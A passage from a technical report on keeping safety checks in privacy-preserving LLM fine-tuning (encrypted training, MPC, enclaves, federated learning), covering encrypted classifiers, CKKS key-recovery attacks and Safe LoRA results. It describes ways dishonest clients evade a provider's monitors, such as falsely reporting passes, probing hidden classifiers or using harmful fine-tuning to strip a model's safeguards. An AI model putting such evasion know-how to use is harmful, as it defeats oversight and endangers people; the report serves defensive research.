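| Searching old data after an incident | Verdict | Verdict | Verdict | Blocked | Verdict |
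| *Who can reveal a verdict* | Client | Client | Client, by sending its share | Nobody | The program in the enclave |

The last row matters as much as the others because, with FHE, the client decrypts the result and decides what to tell the provider, while with a TEE, the program can report directly to the provider. The client agrees to this in advance by releasing its key to that program. A "Verdict" entry doesn't mean the check is fast enough to be practical, since a content filter under FHE would be as slow as everything else under FHE.

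### Checks on the examples

Human review fails even in a TEE, because a person can't work inside an enclave. To allow a review, the client would have to show someone the examples. Losing human review also makes the automatic checks less useful. In the earlier illustration, a good probe raised about 110 flags in 10,000 jobs, but only about 10 were correct, and a provider that receives only the flags can't tell which ones.

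To detect known illegal material, a provider normally hashes each file and looks up the hash in a list. This fails on ciphertexts because encryption is randomized, so the same file produces a different ciphertext each time. Removing the randomness would permit matching but make the scheme insecure, since an attacker trying to tell which of two messages was encrypted could encrypt both and see which ciphertext matched. A server can instead compute how similar an encrypted item is to a known one. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a system that does this with CKKS when auditing AI agents, but a trusted component has to combine the individual similarity scores.

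The arithmetic for activation probes is often easy to do under encryption. *DataShield* (2026) addresses harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety training. Its experiments suggest that a model trained on such data can still recognize harmful requests but becomes more willing to comply with requests in general. The system therefore projects each training example onto a "compliance direction" in the model's activations and filters out the examples that shift the model most. A projection is a weighted sum, which even the simplest encrypted computation does well. In Zama's interactive design, the server could add the direction to its matrix W as one more row, and the client would receive the score with the rest of [Wx].

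The client would then have to pass the score on honestly. The client could also work out the probe, because the method for recovering W, which *SLIP-SEC* (2025) also describes, works as well on a single added row. A client who knew the probe's direction could look for training data that scored well on it. A provider might accept these weaknesses in a check meant to help honest clients avoid accidents, but not in one meant to catch dishonest clients.

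Searching old data differs from the other checks because the provider is looking for something it did not think to look for at the time. Under FHE, the provider may still have the ciphertexts, but they are useless once the client deletes its key. Under MPC, the provider's stored share is useless without the client's, and future advances in code-breaking would not change that. In a TEE, the client approved one particular program, so a new search needs a new program and a new approval, and it is possible only if the first program kept the data. In all three cases, the provider needs the client's cooperation when a guilty client has the most reason to refuse. A court could order the client to hand over its key only if the key still exists.

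### Checks on the training run

In the interactive design, the loss and the adapter's gradients never leave the client, and when the server works alone, it holds them only as ciphertexts.

A provider using FHE can't read the loss, so it can't use it as a safety check or to tell when a model has stopped improving. It therefore couldn't offer billing like Crusoe's, which stops at that point, according to Help Net Security.

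VeilTune already checks hidden gradients for ruined steps and cancels those steps without telling either party. The test catches arithmetic errors, not harmful training, but it shows that a protocol can act on a result that neither party sees.

In federated learning without secure aggregation, each client's adapter update gives the provider quite good evidence. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) uses these updates to identify malicious clients and reduce their influence. Secure aggregation removes this option. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that most existing anomaly detection methods need each client's model in readable form, so secure aggregation makes it easier to slip something harmful into the shared model.

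One compromise is to divide the clients into random groups and disclose only each group's combined model. With 100 clients, one bad update is 1 part in 100 of the full sum, but 1 part in 10 of the sum for a group of ten. Larger groups better hide both individual clients and bad updates. *BaFFLe* (2020) checks only the shared model, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. However, it relies on feedback from the clients, and malicious clients can misreport what they find.

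In an ordinary job with a single client, secure aggregation hides nothing, so the provider can inspect the update fully.

### Who holds the key to the adapter

Testing the model, inspecting its weights and filtering its answers all require the adapter or its output in readable form. The cryptographic method doesn't determine who has that access. Xie and colleagues compare several earlier systems. Rho's team used homomorphic encryption and left the adapter encrypted under the client's key. PrivTuner also uses homomorphic encryption, but the provider keeps the adapter. The provider also keeps it in SAP, which uses split learning, and in SecP-Tuning, which uses MPC.

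In FELID, by Zhang and colleagues, the provider can run a test prompt through the finished model, but the answer comes out encrypted. This is true even if the prompt is readable, because the model's weights are encrypted. Unless the client decrypts the answers for it, the provider can't test or filter the model it hosts. It can still shut the model down, but it has no evidence for doing so.

A client could give the provider a readable adapter but still encrypt its later prompts. The provider could then test the model, but it couldn't read the answers to those prompts or monitor how the client used the model.

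If the provider asks the client to decrypt test results, a dishonest client could falsely report a pass. In the interactive design, it could switch the adapter off and run the test on the original model, so it wouldn't need to invent the answers.

An honest client also takes a risk when it decrypts test results for the server. The definition of secure encryption assumes that nobody decrypts anything for the attacker. A dishonest server could ask the client to decrypt a "test result" that was really one bit of a patient's record, and the client would see only a plausible pass or fail. A thousand such requests could reveal up to 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. A client that agrees to reveal test results therefore needs some way to confirm what the server computed.

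In federated learning the provider has the finished model, but so does every client. The provider can test the shared model after each round and stop training if the model gets worse, but it can't take back the copies clients already have or filter what they do with them.

Research on harmful fine-tuning usually assumes the provider can see and control much more. Both *Surgery* (2026) and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describe a provider that trains and hosts the model, so it is fully responsible for the model's safety and may be legally liable for harmful content the model produces. A provider hosting an adapter encrypted under the client's key would still run the service but lack the means to meet that responsibility. It would probably want a contract that moved the liability to the client, though this would not bind anyone the model harmed.

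VeilTune's arrangement, in which the provider gets the adapter, preserves more checks than any other in the table except federated learning with a single client. But it suits a provider that regards the adapter as its own product, and many paying customers want to own the adapter themselves. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises fine-tuned versions of the open-weight model families Qwen, GLM and Kimi as "custom models you own".

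### Open and closed weights

How much a blocked check matters depends on what a client could do without the provider. With an open-weight model, a client that fails one company's check can go to another company or rent its own GPUs. As a hypothetical example, if a check stopped 90% of harmful jobs but 80% of the clients it stopped then trained the same model elsewhere, it would prevent only 18% of the harm. The real rate at which such clients go elsewhere is unknown, but it is presumably high for determined clients.

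Checks on open models are more useful for honest clients, who have no reason to evade them and may not realize that their data will weaken the model. When encryption prevents the provider from running these checks, an honest client can still do much of the checking itself, if it knows that it should. It has the data, and it can compute the activations because the weights are public. In the interactive design, it also has the finished adapter.

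With a closed model, the provider's checks are the main barrier because few other companies, and sometimes none, offer fine-tuning for that model. Microsoft told developers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so a client whose job failed Microsoft's checks could not take the same model to a competitor. The client could still fine-tune an open model, so the checks only limit access to abilities that open models lack. The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so any particular ability is exclusive to closed models only for a time.

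The methods that block the most checks are mostly unsuitable for closed models. Interactive encryption, ordinary federated learning and VeilTune all give the client some or all of the base model's weights, so a provider would use them only with weights it was willing to share. In that case, the provider's checks would have done little to stop a determined client anyway.

FHE with the server working alone is the troubling case because it can hide the examples, the adapter and the answers from the provider while the closed model stays on the provider's servers. It is currently far too slow for a large model. If faster chips and better algorithms changed that, a client could secretly strip the safeguards from a capable closed model hosted by the provider.

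That leaves TEEs as the realistic option for private fine-tuning of large closed models today, and with a TEE the provider and client can decide which checks to keep. The provider can refuse to release its weights to an enclave whose program lacks a safety test, and the client can refuse to release its data if the program reports too much. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) applies this idea to safety audits. Each participant verifies the software for itself, and data is released only if every measurement matches. *Attestable Audits* (2025) similarly runs safety benchmarks inside a TEE and publishes the signed results. A provider of a closed model is in a strong position to insist on such a test, because the client can't get the model without the provider's consent. Without the test, the provider will know as little about the finished model as it would under FHE.

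## Can a content check run on data that stays hidden?

A provider can run a classifier on encrypted examples in the same way that it runs the model on them. But the classifier's output is also encrypted, and only the client, the party being checked, has the key to read it.

The verdict on one example is 1 for "flagged" or 0 for "allowed". In the small encryption scheme from earlier, with the key s = 7, a modulus of 1000 and a scale of 100, a "flagged" verdict might be encrypted as (13, 194), because 13 × 7 + 3 + 100 = 194, where 3 is the accumulated error and 100 is the verdict multiplied by the scale. The provider cannot tell this ciphertext from an encryption of 0.

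### Asking the client to decrypt the verdict

The client could decrypt v and report it, but a client with harmful data would report 0. The provider can therefore also ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Here the client would prove that it knows a key s that matches its public key, and that 194 − 13s is within 50 of 100v. With s = 7 the difference is 103, so the statement holds for v = 1 and fails for v = 0. This proof covers a single decryption, so it is far easier than a proof about a whole training run.

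The provider can also do without a proof, as an illustration with invented numbers shows. It picks two random codes, 417 for "allowed" and 862 for "flagged", and computes this under encryption (in a scheme with room for larger numbers):

417 + 445v

The client decrypts the result, sees 862 and sends it back. It can't tell which verdict 862 stands for, and it can't change the verdict because it doesn't know the other code. With 64-bit codes, it has almost no chance of guessing the other one. If the client refuses to reply, the provider can treat that as a failed check.

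The codes work only if v is exactly 0 or 1, but classifiers produce scores, and the server can only approximate a comparison between a hidden score and a threshold. The codes also make it easier for a dishonest provider to have the client decrypt part of a record instead of a result. A 64-bit code can hold eight characters, and the client would see a meaningless number in either case.

### Giving an auditor part of the key

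Suppose instead that the client splits its key between the provider, which gets 450, and an independent auditor, which gets 557. The shares add up to 1007, which is 7 mod 1000. To open (13, 194), the provider multiplies 13 by its share and gets 5850, or 850 mod 1000. The auditor gets 7241, or 241. Then

194 − 850 − 241 = −897, which is 103 mod 1000

and 103 divided by 100 rounds to 1. The client has no part in this, so it can neither lie nor refuse.

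The auditor must add random error to its 241 before sending it. Otherwise the provider could solve 13x = 241 mod 1000, get x = 557 and have the whole key. The auditor must also refuse to help decrypt anything except verdicts, which is hard because an encrypted verdict looks just like an encrypted training example. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to repeat the provider's computation or check a proof of it. If the provider and the auditor collude, or a court orders both to cooperate, they can read everything.

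### Functional encryption and a one-bit computation

With functional encryption, the client gives the provider a special key that reveals one function of the data and nothing else. Say an example consists of the numbers 3 and 4, and the classifier's score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4. The client encrypts each number under a separate key, 7 and 11, but with the same random a = 13:

3 becomes 13 × 7 + 2 + 300 = 393

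4 becomes 13 × 11 − 1 + 400 = 542

It then gives the provider the single number k = 2 × 7 − 11 = 3. The provider computes

2 × 393 − 542 − 13 × 3 = 205

which is a score of about 2. It can't decrypt either input, because many pairs of keys would give k = 3.

The client made k, so it knows exactly which check it has allowed, including the classifier's weights. To change the classifier, the provider needs another key, and in this example two different keys would reveal both inputs. The provider also learns the score, which reveals more than a yes or no.

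Practical functional encryption schemes can handle weighted sums and products of pairs of inputs. In 2018 Edouard Dufour-Sans, Romain Gay and David Pointcheval used one to classify encrypted handwritten digits in a few seconds with 97.54% accuracy. Schemes for arbitrary programs exist in theory but are nowhere near practical. Fine-tuning adds a further problem because the client encrypts its data separately for the check and for the training. It could submit harmless examples to the check and train on others, unless it proves that the two sets are the same.

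MPC suits the task better because it can compare hidden numbers exactly and reveal only the outcome. For example, the client and the provider might hold shares 617 and 384 of a verdict, which add up to 1001, or 1 mod 1000. The client reveals the verdict by sending its share to the provider. To stop the client from altering its share first, the parties need a stricter protocol that attaches a secret check value to each share. The parties can also combine the verdicts before revealing anything, so that the provider learns only whether, say, more than five examples in the dataset were bad.

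### When a shared verdict endangers the key

Most of the encrypted training systems use CKKS. As the small example showed, the error left in a shared CKKS result can reveal the key. If the client reports a verdict of 1.03 and the provider knows it should be exactly 1, the provider can calculate that the error is 0.03.

Li and Micciancio (2020), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, turned this into a practical attack that usually recovers the complete key quickly. They tested it against four open-source libraries (HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE) on common calculations such as means and variances. The attacker only needs to see some decrypted results and doesn't tamper with anything.

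The usual definition of secure encryption did not cover this because the attacker in its guessing game never sees a decryption. Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger game. The attacker again chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one, but may now also see the decrypted result of a calculation, provided the correct result is the same for both messages. A content check meets this condition when two harmless datasets should both give "allowed". The decrypted verdict then shouldn't help anyone tell them apart, but with plain CKKS it might, because the errors in the two results differ.

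The fixes are again rounding and added noise, which OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* also lists. Rounding is enough against an honest-but-curious provider unless the score is close to a rounding boundary, but a dishonest provider can create such a case on purpose. For example, the ciphertext (13, 194) decrypts to 103, which rounds to 1. If the provider adds 46 to the second number, the result is 149, which still rounds to 1, but adding 47 gives 150, which rounds to 2. From the switch at 47, the provider can work out that the error was 3, so 13s = 194 − 103 = 91 and s = 7. About seven well-chosen questions would be enough to find the switch.

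Enough added noise protects against both kinds of provider. Suppose the true error is between 0 and 5, and the client adds a random whole number between −5 million and 5 million before releasing a result. Changing the error from 0 to 5 shifts the range of possible results by 5 out of about 10 million, so a single result improves an attacker's chance of telling the two apart by less than one in a million. The scale must be much larger than the noise to keep the verdict readable, which uses up part of the modulus. This is less of a problem for a verdict than for most results because only one bit of it matters. The protection weakens with each result the client releases, so the client must decide in advance how many to release.

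The client also has to prepare for the largest possible error, not a typical one. If a server adds up 100 ciphertexts with independent errors of about 3, the errors partly cancel and the total error is around 30. If it adds up 100 copies of one ciphertext, the errors don't cancel and the total is about 300. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) describes successful attacks on systems whose noise was sized for the average case. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues report widespread confusion about how to configure CKKS securely for a given application.

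This danger doesn't arise in ordinary encrypted training, where the client keeps every decrypted result to itself. It arises with a content check because the provider wants the verdict, so the client has to share a decrypted result.

### Filtering without learning the verdict

The provider may not need to know v. It can use the encrypted verdict to remove flagged examples from training by multiplying each example's gradient by (1 − v). The table shows one step with three examples and a single weight, using invented numbers.

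| Example | Verdict v | Gradient | Gradient × (1 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The third example would have dominated the update, but now it contributes nothing. The server does this entirely on ciphertexts, without detecting which example it dropped or whether it dropped any. VeilTune similarly uses a hidden bit to cancel ruined training steps.

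The extra computation is small. The server can multiply each example's error signal by (1 − v) at the model's output, before the backward pass starts, and the factor carries through to every layer. This avoids computing a separate gradient for each example, which would take a lot of computation. For a batch of 16 examples, the server scales 16 sets of output errors.

Even small errors in v can matter. If the classifier gives the third example a score of 0.97 rather than exactly 1, then 0.09 of its gradient gets through. AdamW, the optimizer in FELID and Rho's system, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so if every example in the dataset is harmful and scores 0.97, all the gradients shrink to 3% of their size and the optimizer largely scales them back up.

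The server can push scores toward 0 or 1 with a polynomial such as 3v² − 2v³. One application turns 0.97 into 0.9974, and a second gives 0.99998. Each application uses two of the nine levels that Rho's system has between refreshes. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 no matter how many times the server applies the polynomial.

If a client submits 1,000 harmful examples and the classifier removes 99% of them, ten remain, and ten were enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training.

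Gating releases no verdict, so it doesn't endanger the key or reveal anything about the data to the provider. For the same reason, the provider can't detect and suspend a client that tries to misuse the service. If the classifier wrongly flags an honest client's good examples, the client gets a worse model and no explanation. The server could send the encrypted verdicts to the client to decrypt, but this would also help a dishonest client learn what the classifier lets through. Gating seems best suited to preventing accidents.

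### How fast are encrypted classifiers?

Simple text classifiers can already run quickly on hidden data. In 2021 Amanda Resende and colleagues used MPC to build a spam filter for text messages. The filter uses naive Bayes, which adds up a score for each word. It classified a message in under 340 milliseconds with a vocabulary of 5,200 words, and in 21 milliseconds with a smaller vocabulary and a message of typical length. A filter like this could screen 1,000 short examples in a few minutes, but it would miss harm that depends on meaning rather than on particular words.

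In 2022, Eunsang Lee and colleagues reported that a neural network sorted small photographs encrypted with CKKS into ten categories with 91.3% accuracy, almost the same as without encryption. Each image took about 38 minutes on an ordinary processor. The following year, Donghwan Kim and colleagues used a GPU to cut the time for the same kind of network to 1.4 seconds per image. At that speed, a provider could check 1,000 small images in 23 minutes.

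Language models are slower. NEXUS, a system presented in 2025, takes 37.3 seconds to run a BERT model on an encrypted text, so checking 1,000 examples would take a little over ten hours. FELID takes about 41 seconds per example for each pass of training, on a much smaller model. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different hardware, but a client who can tolerate the wait for encrypted training could probably tolerate the wait for the check as well.

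BERT, from 2018, is poor at detecting harmful examples. Safety classifiers built on modern language models often have billions of weights. One with 8 billion has around 80 times as many as the usual BERT, and would take about 50 minutes per text at NEXUS's speed if the time grew in proportion to the number of weights.

A linear probe on the model's own activations avoids most of this computation, because the server has already computed the activations for training. The provider would have to retrain the probe on the version of the model it uses under encryption, since replacing softmax changes the activations. Youstra's team reported 99% accuracy using readable activations from ordinary models, so that figure may not hold under encryption.

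### Matching against a list of known material

Sometimes the provider only needs to know whether a file is on a list, not to judge its content. Private matching can check this by comparing hidden fingerprints without revealing either side's collection. One old method relies on the fact that raising a number to the power c and then p gives the same result as raising it to p and then c.

Suppose the client's file has the fingerprint 3 and the provider's list contains 3 and 8. Both parties work mod 23. The client's secret exponent is 4 and the provider's is 5.

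1. The client computes 3⁴ = 81, which is 12 mod 23, and sends 12.
2. The provider raises its list to the power 5 and sends 13 and 16.
3. The client raises those to the power 4, gets 18 and 9, and returns them in random order.
4. The provider raises the client's 12 to the power 5 and gets 18.

The provider finds 18 among the returned numbers, so it knows the file is on the list. With realistic numbers, hundreds of digits long, neither side can undo the other's exponent. The client doesn't learn what is on the list, and the provider learns nothing about files that don't match.

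Apple proposed a system of this kind in August 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo with a program called NeuralHash, designed so that resizing or slightly editing a photo left its fingerprint unchanged. The phone would then compare the fingerprint with a disguised list stored on the device and attach an encrypted result that the phone's owner couldn't read.

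Apple wouldn't see individual matches either. Each matching photo would contain one share of a decryption key, and Apple would need about 30 shares to reconstruct the key. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple employees would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone. The list would contain only fingerprints supplied by at least two child-safety organizations in different jurisdictions, to keep any one government from adding its own targets.

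Within weeks, researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after wide criticism and abandoned it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance. The objections mainly concerned the fingerprints and who would control the list, and the cryptography had not been broken.

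Matching would help a fine-tuning provider detect illegal images and perhaps harmful datasets that already circulate publicly. It would rarely catch new text, because rewording a sentence changes its fingerprint, and it would not catch data that looks harmless on its own.

In 2023, Sarah Scheffler and Jonathan Mayer surveyed content moderation under end-to-end encryption, covering malware, spam, hate speech, terrorist content and child abuse images. They treat moderation as a pipeline with several stages, one of which is detection. Most of the methods above solve detection but don't specify how the provider should respond to a flag.

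### Running the classifier in trusted hardware

Running the check inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) mostly solves the problem of getting the verdict to the provider, because the program in the enclave can report it directly. The client then has to worry about what else the program might send.

Tinfoil, the enclave company that hosts Silo, runs such a check in its chat service. In *Safety Without Compromising on Privacy*, posted on September 14, 2026, Tinfoil describes evaluating models before it hosts them and running separate safeguard models only inside enclaves. The safeguards check the chat model's answers against part of the company's usage policy. If an answer breaks the rules, the enclave releases a flag and the conversation's ID, according to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*. The text and the category of violation stay inside. Tinfoil's *Privacy Policy* provides for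 notifying the user and for suspending or banning repeat violators.

These safeguards don't cover Tinfoil's programming interface or its Containers product, which lets customers run their own training pipelines. A company that offers fine-tuning on Containers must therefore supply its own check. It could publish the training program and the classifier, with its weights and threshold, or give them to reviewers the client trusts. Once the attestation matched the reviewed version, the client would release its data key. The classifier would then examine the data before training began, and the enclave would send the provider no information about the content except whether it passed.

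The client could thus see from the attestation which rules apply before handing anything over. This only works if the attestation covers everything that affects the check. Tinfoil includes a fingerprint of the model's weights, so the enclave can't load different ones unnoticed. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that settings and other inputs left out of the signed measurement are perhaps the most likely point of failure. For example, if the threshold were in a separate settings file, someone could change it so that the classifier flagged everything or nothing, without changing the attestation. The program also has to run the classifier, not just include it.

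Each attestation covers only one enclave. As Gloria Z points out, a machine's operator can start another, unmonitored virtual machine beside it.

If the provider publishes the classifier's weights, a dishonest client can privately test and revise its data until it passes. If the provider publishes only a hash, the client can check that the classifier hasn't changed but can't tell what it detects. Independent reviewers could inspect a secret classifier on the client's behalf, and the one-bit output limits how much the classifier can reveal about the data if they miss something.

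Reviewers do miss flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at companies that run models in TEEs, both disclosed in November 2026. At Phala, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the flaw was in software inside the enclave. Outside reviewers had noticed an unprotected control route there months earlier but hadn't seen how an attacker could reach and use it. Four volunteer reviews of a third service, Venice, including one by Miller, missed a flaw in the same code. Clients that rely on attestation depend on this kind of review work, and much of it is unpaid.

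### Changing the classifier and repeating the question

One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a provider that can change the classifier can test for something different each time. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one record among a million. The client therefore needs to control both how many checks the provider runs and what they test for. Methods differ widely in how much of this control they give the client.

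| Method | Who can change the classifier | What the provider learns | What a false positive leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client decrypts | Provider, unnoticed unless it proves what it ran | One bit per check | A refusal the client can dispute |
| Split key | Provider, if the auditor agrees or doesn't notice | One bit per check | A refusal nobody can investigate without the client |
| Functional encryption | Provider, with a new key from the client | The score | A refusal, with a score to show how close it was |
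| MPC | Provider, unnoticed if its weights are hidden | One bit per job, if the parties combine verdicts | A refusal the client can dispute |
| Gradient gating | Provider, unnoticed | Nothing | A missing example and no warning |
| Private matching | Whoever keeps the list | Which files match, or whether they pass a threshold | In Apple's design, review by an employee |
| TEE | Provider, with a new attestation | Whatever the approved program releases | A refusal, or a second check in the enclave |

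The client can learn about the classifier by resubmitting modified data, which is cheaper if the provider, like Microsoft, doesn't charge for failed jobs. A provider that can read the data could notice that a client keeps sending variations of the same file, but one that can't read it sees only a series of failures. It would therefore have to limit the number of attempts, which would also hinder honest clients trying to fix a mistake.

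### Who looks at a flag?

When a provider can read the data, it can have a person review doubtful cases. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists human review alongside classifiers, hash-matching and blocklists. Without human review, the provider in the earlier illustration must either turn away 100 honest clients along with the 10 dishonest ones or ignore most of its flags.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently faced this problem with business customers' prompts, and both have moved the human review to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which automated checks look for patterns across many interactions. OpenAI's staff see only an alert's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can share its content to appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI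 had given few details about how it would handle false positives. The one exception to the privacy rule is that images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material still go to human reviewers, because the law requires OpenAI to report such material.

Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers keep 30 days of prompts and answers in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, and software run by the cloud service scans them from time to time. Anthropic gets an alert but can't see the conversation. The customer has to provide the security staff to investigate alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

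Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when the customer is a bank and the suspect is a thief with stolen credentials or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions. The bank wants to catch them, and its staff already have permission to read the data. But neither system covers fine-tuning data. In that case the suspect may be the customer itself, and the alert would warn the suspect.

A second automated reviewer could take over some of the work. Gloria Z suggests passing flagged data to another private AI system that makes the moderation decision. If that system wrongly upheld 1% of false flags, only one of the 100 honest clients would still be flagged. In practice, the two systems would probably make mistakes on the same examples, so the gain would be smaller.

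The provider could also ask a flagged client to reveal only the examples that caused the flag. Suppose that 90 of the 100 honest clients agree and all 10 dishonest ones refuse. Half of the 20 clients who refuse are then dishonest, up from one in eleven of those flagged. But the honest clients who refuse would mostly be those that aren't allowed to show their data to anyone, such as hospitals and law firms, which are the clients private fine-tuning is meant to serve.

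## What can the provider enforce, or have proved, without reading the data?

A flag is of little use if only the client can investigate it. A provider that runs the training can avoid relying on flags by changing the training for every client in ways that make harmful fine-tuning less effective. These changes have worked fairly well on unencrypted data, but nobody appears to have tested them under encryption. If the client controls the update, the provider can instead ask for a proof that the hidden data or the update has some property. Such proofs are rigorous, but the property they establish is rarely that the data is harmless.

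### Adding safety examples

The provider can add its own examples, in which the model refuses harmful requests, to every batch. If they make up a share λ of the batch, training minimizes

(1 − λ) × client's loss + λ × safety loss

The gradients combine in the same proportions, so under FHE the server only has to add them. FELID, for example, trains on batches of 16. The server could multiply each encrypted batch by an unencrypted mask that zeroes two of the 16 places, then add two of its own examples there, which makes λ = 0.125. The client can't prevent this. Each batch would have 14 places left for the client's data, so one pass through the 3,668 examples in FELID's paraphrase task would take 262 steps instead of 230, or about 47 hours instead of 42.

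The provider sees the loss only as a ciphertext, even on its own examples, so it can't tell whether the model is learning to refuse.

### Limiting the size of the change

The provider can also cap the size of each gradient g at a limit c:

g ← g × min(1, c/‖g‖)

The norm ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of g. Under FHE, squaring and adding are fairly easy, but taking the square root, dividing and choosing the smaller number all need polynomial approximations. Doing this separately for every example would take a lot of computation, but doing it once per step, for the combined gradient, would probably add little to the 919 bootstrapping operations FELID already needs.

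The cap may not achieve much, because AdamW rescales the gradients and would largely undo it. With AdamW, the learning rate η and the number of steps T limit the change, because no weight can move much further than η × T. The provider sets both, along with the adapter's rank. None of these limits requires any encrypted computation, and fewer steps or a lower rank reduce the computation needed for the job.

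Tight limits on training still leave room for harm. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) removed the safeguards of Llama-2-7B-Chat by training rank-8 adapters on 100 harmful examples. Five passes in batches of five took only 100 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00005. If they used AdamW, no adapter weight moved much more than 0.005.

A limit on training steps could even hurt honest clients. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless data. Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and recovered in later ones, so a provider that limited steps might end training when the model was least safe.

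### Projecting the update

Safe LoRA changes the direction of the update. It compares the weights of a model before and after instruction and safety training, and treats the difference as a guide to which directions are safe. For each weight matrix,

V = W(aligned) − W(base)

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

The method then replaces the adapter's update UD with CUD. As a simplified example, suppose safety training moved a pair of weights in the direction (3, 4) and fine-tuning moved them by (2, 1). An exact projection keeps the part of (2, 1) that points along (3, 4), which is (1.2, 1.6), and discards the rest, (0.8, −0.6).

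This suits FHE well because the provider can read C, which never changes. Multiplying the encrypted U by C is therefore the same kind of operation as multiplying an encrypted activation by W. If C is as large as W and U has 16 columns, the projection takes about as much work as passing 16 tokens through W, and the server does it only once, after training.

Projecting every matrix also removes useful learning, so Hsu and colleagues usually project only those where the update and its projection differ a lot. They measure the similarity

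s = ⟨UD, CUD⟩ / (‖UD‖ ‖CUD‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and they project if s falls below a threshold τ. The norms, the division and the comparison are all awkward under FHE. The server can avoid the roots and the division by checking whether

⟨UD, CUD⟩² < τ² ‖UD‖² ‖CUD‖²

The projection still needs one comparison per matrix, which comes to 64 for the whole job with Hsu's Llama-2 adapters. Each result could be a hidden bit that switches the projection on or off for that matrix, like the bit that removes flagged examples. The provider wouldn't learn which matrices it had changed.

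C is not quite a true projection. Hsu's exact formula is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but if V is square and invertible, this equals the identity matrix and changes nothing. The faster C weakens directions that safety training used little, and depending on the size of V it can also shrink the whole update. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit may therefore come from making the change smaller. (The exact version also reduced harm in Hsu's tests, so V may not have been invertible in practice.)

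### The evidence from unencrypted training

Hsu and colleagues compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it failed 3.03% of the time.

| Training data | Ordinary adapter | Safety examples added | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.76% | 1.21% | 3.03% |
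| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.45% | 10.30% | 8.79% |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.67% | 80% | 6.67% |

Mixing did badly in the last row because Hsu's team added only ten safety examples in every experiment, which was about 0.02% of the data here. A provider that fills two places in every batch with safety examples would add far more. The 86.67% also overstates the harm, because it counts any answer without a typical refusal phrase. GPT-4 rated those answers 2.25 on average on a harm scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.66 after training on harmful data.

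In the second row, the threshold selected 7 of the 64 matrices. The model kept nearly all of its improvement at summarizing, scoring 49.79% against 50.66% without projection and 34% before fine-tuning. Safe LoRA worked less well on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same data, where it had to project about 35% of the adapter matrices and reduced failures to refuse only from 20.61% to 10.30%.

Vishnubhotla's team, working on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, found a less favorable trade-off. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on school math problems, the safest version of Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers from 6.93% to 2.50% but cut accuracy from 68% to 50%. The most accurate version kept accuracy at 68% with 3.18% harmful answers. The researchers could choose between these versions because they could read both scores, which a provider using FHE can't do. With Qwen-3-8B and science questions,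 even the safest version gave slightly more harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, 6.57% against 5.71%. Some of the study's scores are unreliable because the automatic judge often rated meaningless one-letter answers as unsafe.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) questions whether safe directions exist at all. The researchers fine-tuned five open models on data that was 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the parts of the update along the main directions of safety training. Harmfulness fell, but so did math ability. They also fine-tuned on purely harmful data and kept only the parts of the update along those directions. If the directions were specifically safe, this should have made the models less harmful than keeping random directions. But for Llama-3.2-1B, with three quarters of the directions kept, harmfulness was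 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two kinds of random directions.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that such constraints control how much a model's behavior changes, not whether the change is good or bad. This fits Safe LoRA's result on purely harmful data, where the model ended up almost identical to the original in both safety and general ability. It fits the summarizing result less well, because there Safe LoRA removed most of the harm but little of the skill. A provider could reasonably use projection to reduce accidental damage, but it shouldn't assume the rest of the update is safe.

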